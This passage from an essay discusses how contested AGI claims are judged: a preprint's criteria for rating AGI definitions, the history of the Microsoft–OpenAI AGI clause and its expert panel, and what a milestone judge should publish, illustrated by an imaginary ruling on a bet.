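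The argument restarted in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra's high ARC-AGI-3 score led to headlines about AGI. ARC Prize did not claim that the score showed AGI, and *Expansión* reported that Marcus rejected the idea. An organisation can certify a score without endorsing what others infer from it, and a ledger can likewise record the score while marking the AGI entry as contested.

### One body of evidence and several definitions

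People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about whether AGI has been achieved because they define it differently. J. E. Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration, built a framework for showing this in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 preprint.

The framework rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether it leads to a test with an agreed outcome
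- whether it requires breadth that nobody can adjust after seeing the results
- whether it specifies if a system must set its own goals
- whether it names a clear standard of comparison
- whether its meaning stays the same over time

There is no total score. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies success, whether anyone can check or appeal the verdict, and who may change the rule.

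Aguilera Briones then used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition measures | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | A composite of popular claims | Arrived, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Ability to replace workers | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
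| Position on a scale of abilities | Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | Not arrived ("Emerging") |
| A full profile of mental abilities | *A Definition of AGI* | Not arrived, because of gaps such as memory |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests | Not arrived (24% on one 2025 test) |

A sixth position holds that no single definition is possible or desirable, so it gives no verdict.

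Only the definition based on chosen tasks could certify that the milestone had been reached, and it had the worst ratings, with "low" on four of the five criteria. It requires only a better score than a well-educated adult's on whichever tasks the claimant picks. Much of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which suggests that the system must match the adult's whole range of abilities.

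The low ratings are partly due to how Aguilera Briones wrote the example. Other definitions came from published sources, but this one is a composite that doesn't specify the tasks. If a supporter fixed a broad list of tasks in advance, the definition would deserve better ratings. The ratings also measure whether a definition is fit for public verdicts, so a low rating doesn't show that the definition is false.

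Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, wrote the criteria, did all the scoring and ran the demonstration. He checked the result by regrouping the definitions, but he designed the new groups too and acknowledges that this was not an independent test. Having two people score the same definitions separately would show whether the ratings reflect the definitions or one reader's opinion. The verdicts also need updating, since Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results could change the one on learning new skills.

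### The Microsoft–OpenAI panel

For several years, deciding whether AGI had been achieved also had commercial consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) traces the later history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", which is too vague for a contract. The Information later reported that a 2023 agreement had instead tied AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit would have been easier to measure, but it doesn't compare AI systems with people.

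Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last until AGI, and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments until the panel verified it. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

OpenAI would therefore have gained from a "yes" and Microsoft from a "no", so an outside panel was a clear improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone. But the announcement didn't define AGI, name the panel's members or provide a route of appeal. It also didn't specify who would choose the experts, which would have been the obvious point of dispute.

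In February 2026, the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Under it, Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel.

Willison infers that the clause is dead, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. The new terms leave little doubt about this for the payments and the exclusive rights. The research rights are less certain because the April announcement doesn't mention them. A panel verdict could in principle still end them before 2030. Most of the terms that depended on a verdict, which the companies might have fought over in court, now depend on dates instead.

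### What a judge should publish

Whoever decides on a milestone should publish at least five things with the verdict:

- **The rule.** Readers need the exact wording, the date the judge adopted it and any later clarification.
- **The evidence.** This means the outputs and the marks, including the failures, so that somebody else can grade them again.
- **The interests.** A judge should disclose any money, employment or published forecast that makes one verdict more welcome, and who chose and paid the judges.
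- **The dissent.** A panel should publish minority opinions. A judge working alone can write the best case against the verdict, as *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* does by explaining how a narrower reading of one prediction would make it correct.
- **The route of appeal.** People should know who will hear an objection, on what grounds and by what date. In a bet, nobody should pay until that date has passed.

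The table applies this to an imaginary ruling on the legal-brief task in the Marcus–Brundage bet.

| Part of the ruling | What the panel publishes |
|---|---|
| Rule | In June 2027 the panel decided that a system must write 30 briefs for unpublished disputes. None may cite an invented case, and lawyers must find at least 24 persuasive. |
| Evidence | The lawyers found 26 briefs persuasive, but one brief cited a case that does not exist. All 30 briefs and the lawyers' marks are online. |
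| Interests | Marcus and Brundage chose the three judges together and paid them equally. One judge advises a company that sells legal software. |
| Verdict | Unmet, by two votes to one. |
| Dissent | The third judge would have allowed one invented case in 30 briefs, because human lawyers sometimes cite cases wrongly. |
| Appeal | Until 31 March 2028, either side may submit evidence that the case exists or that the lawyers made a marking error. Three new judges will decide. |
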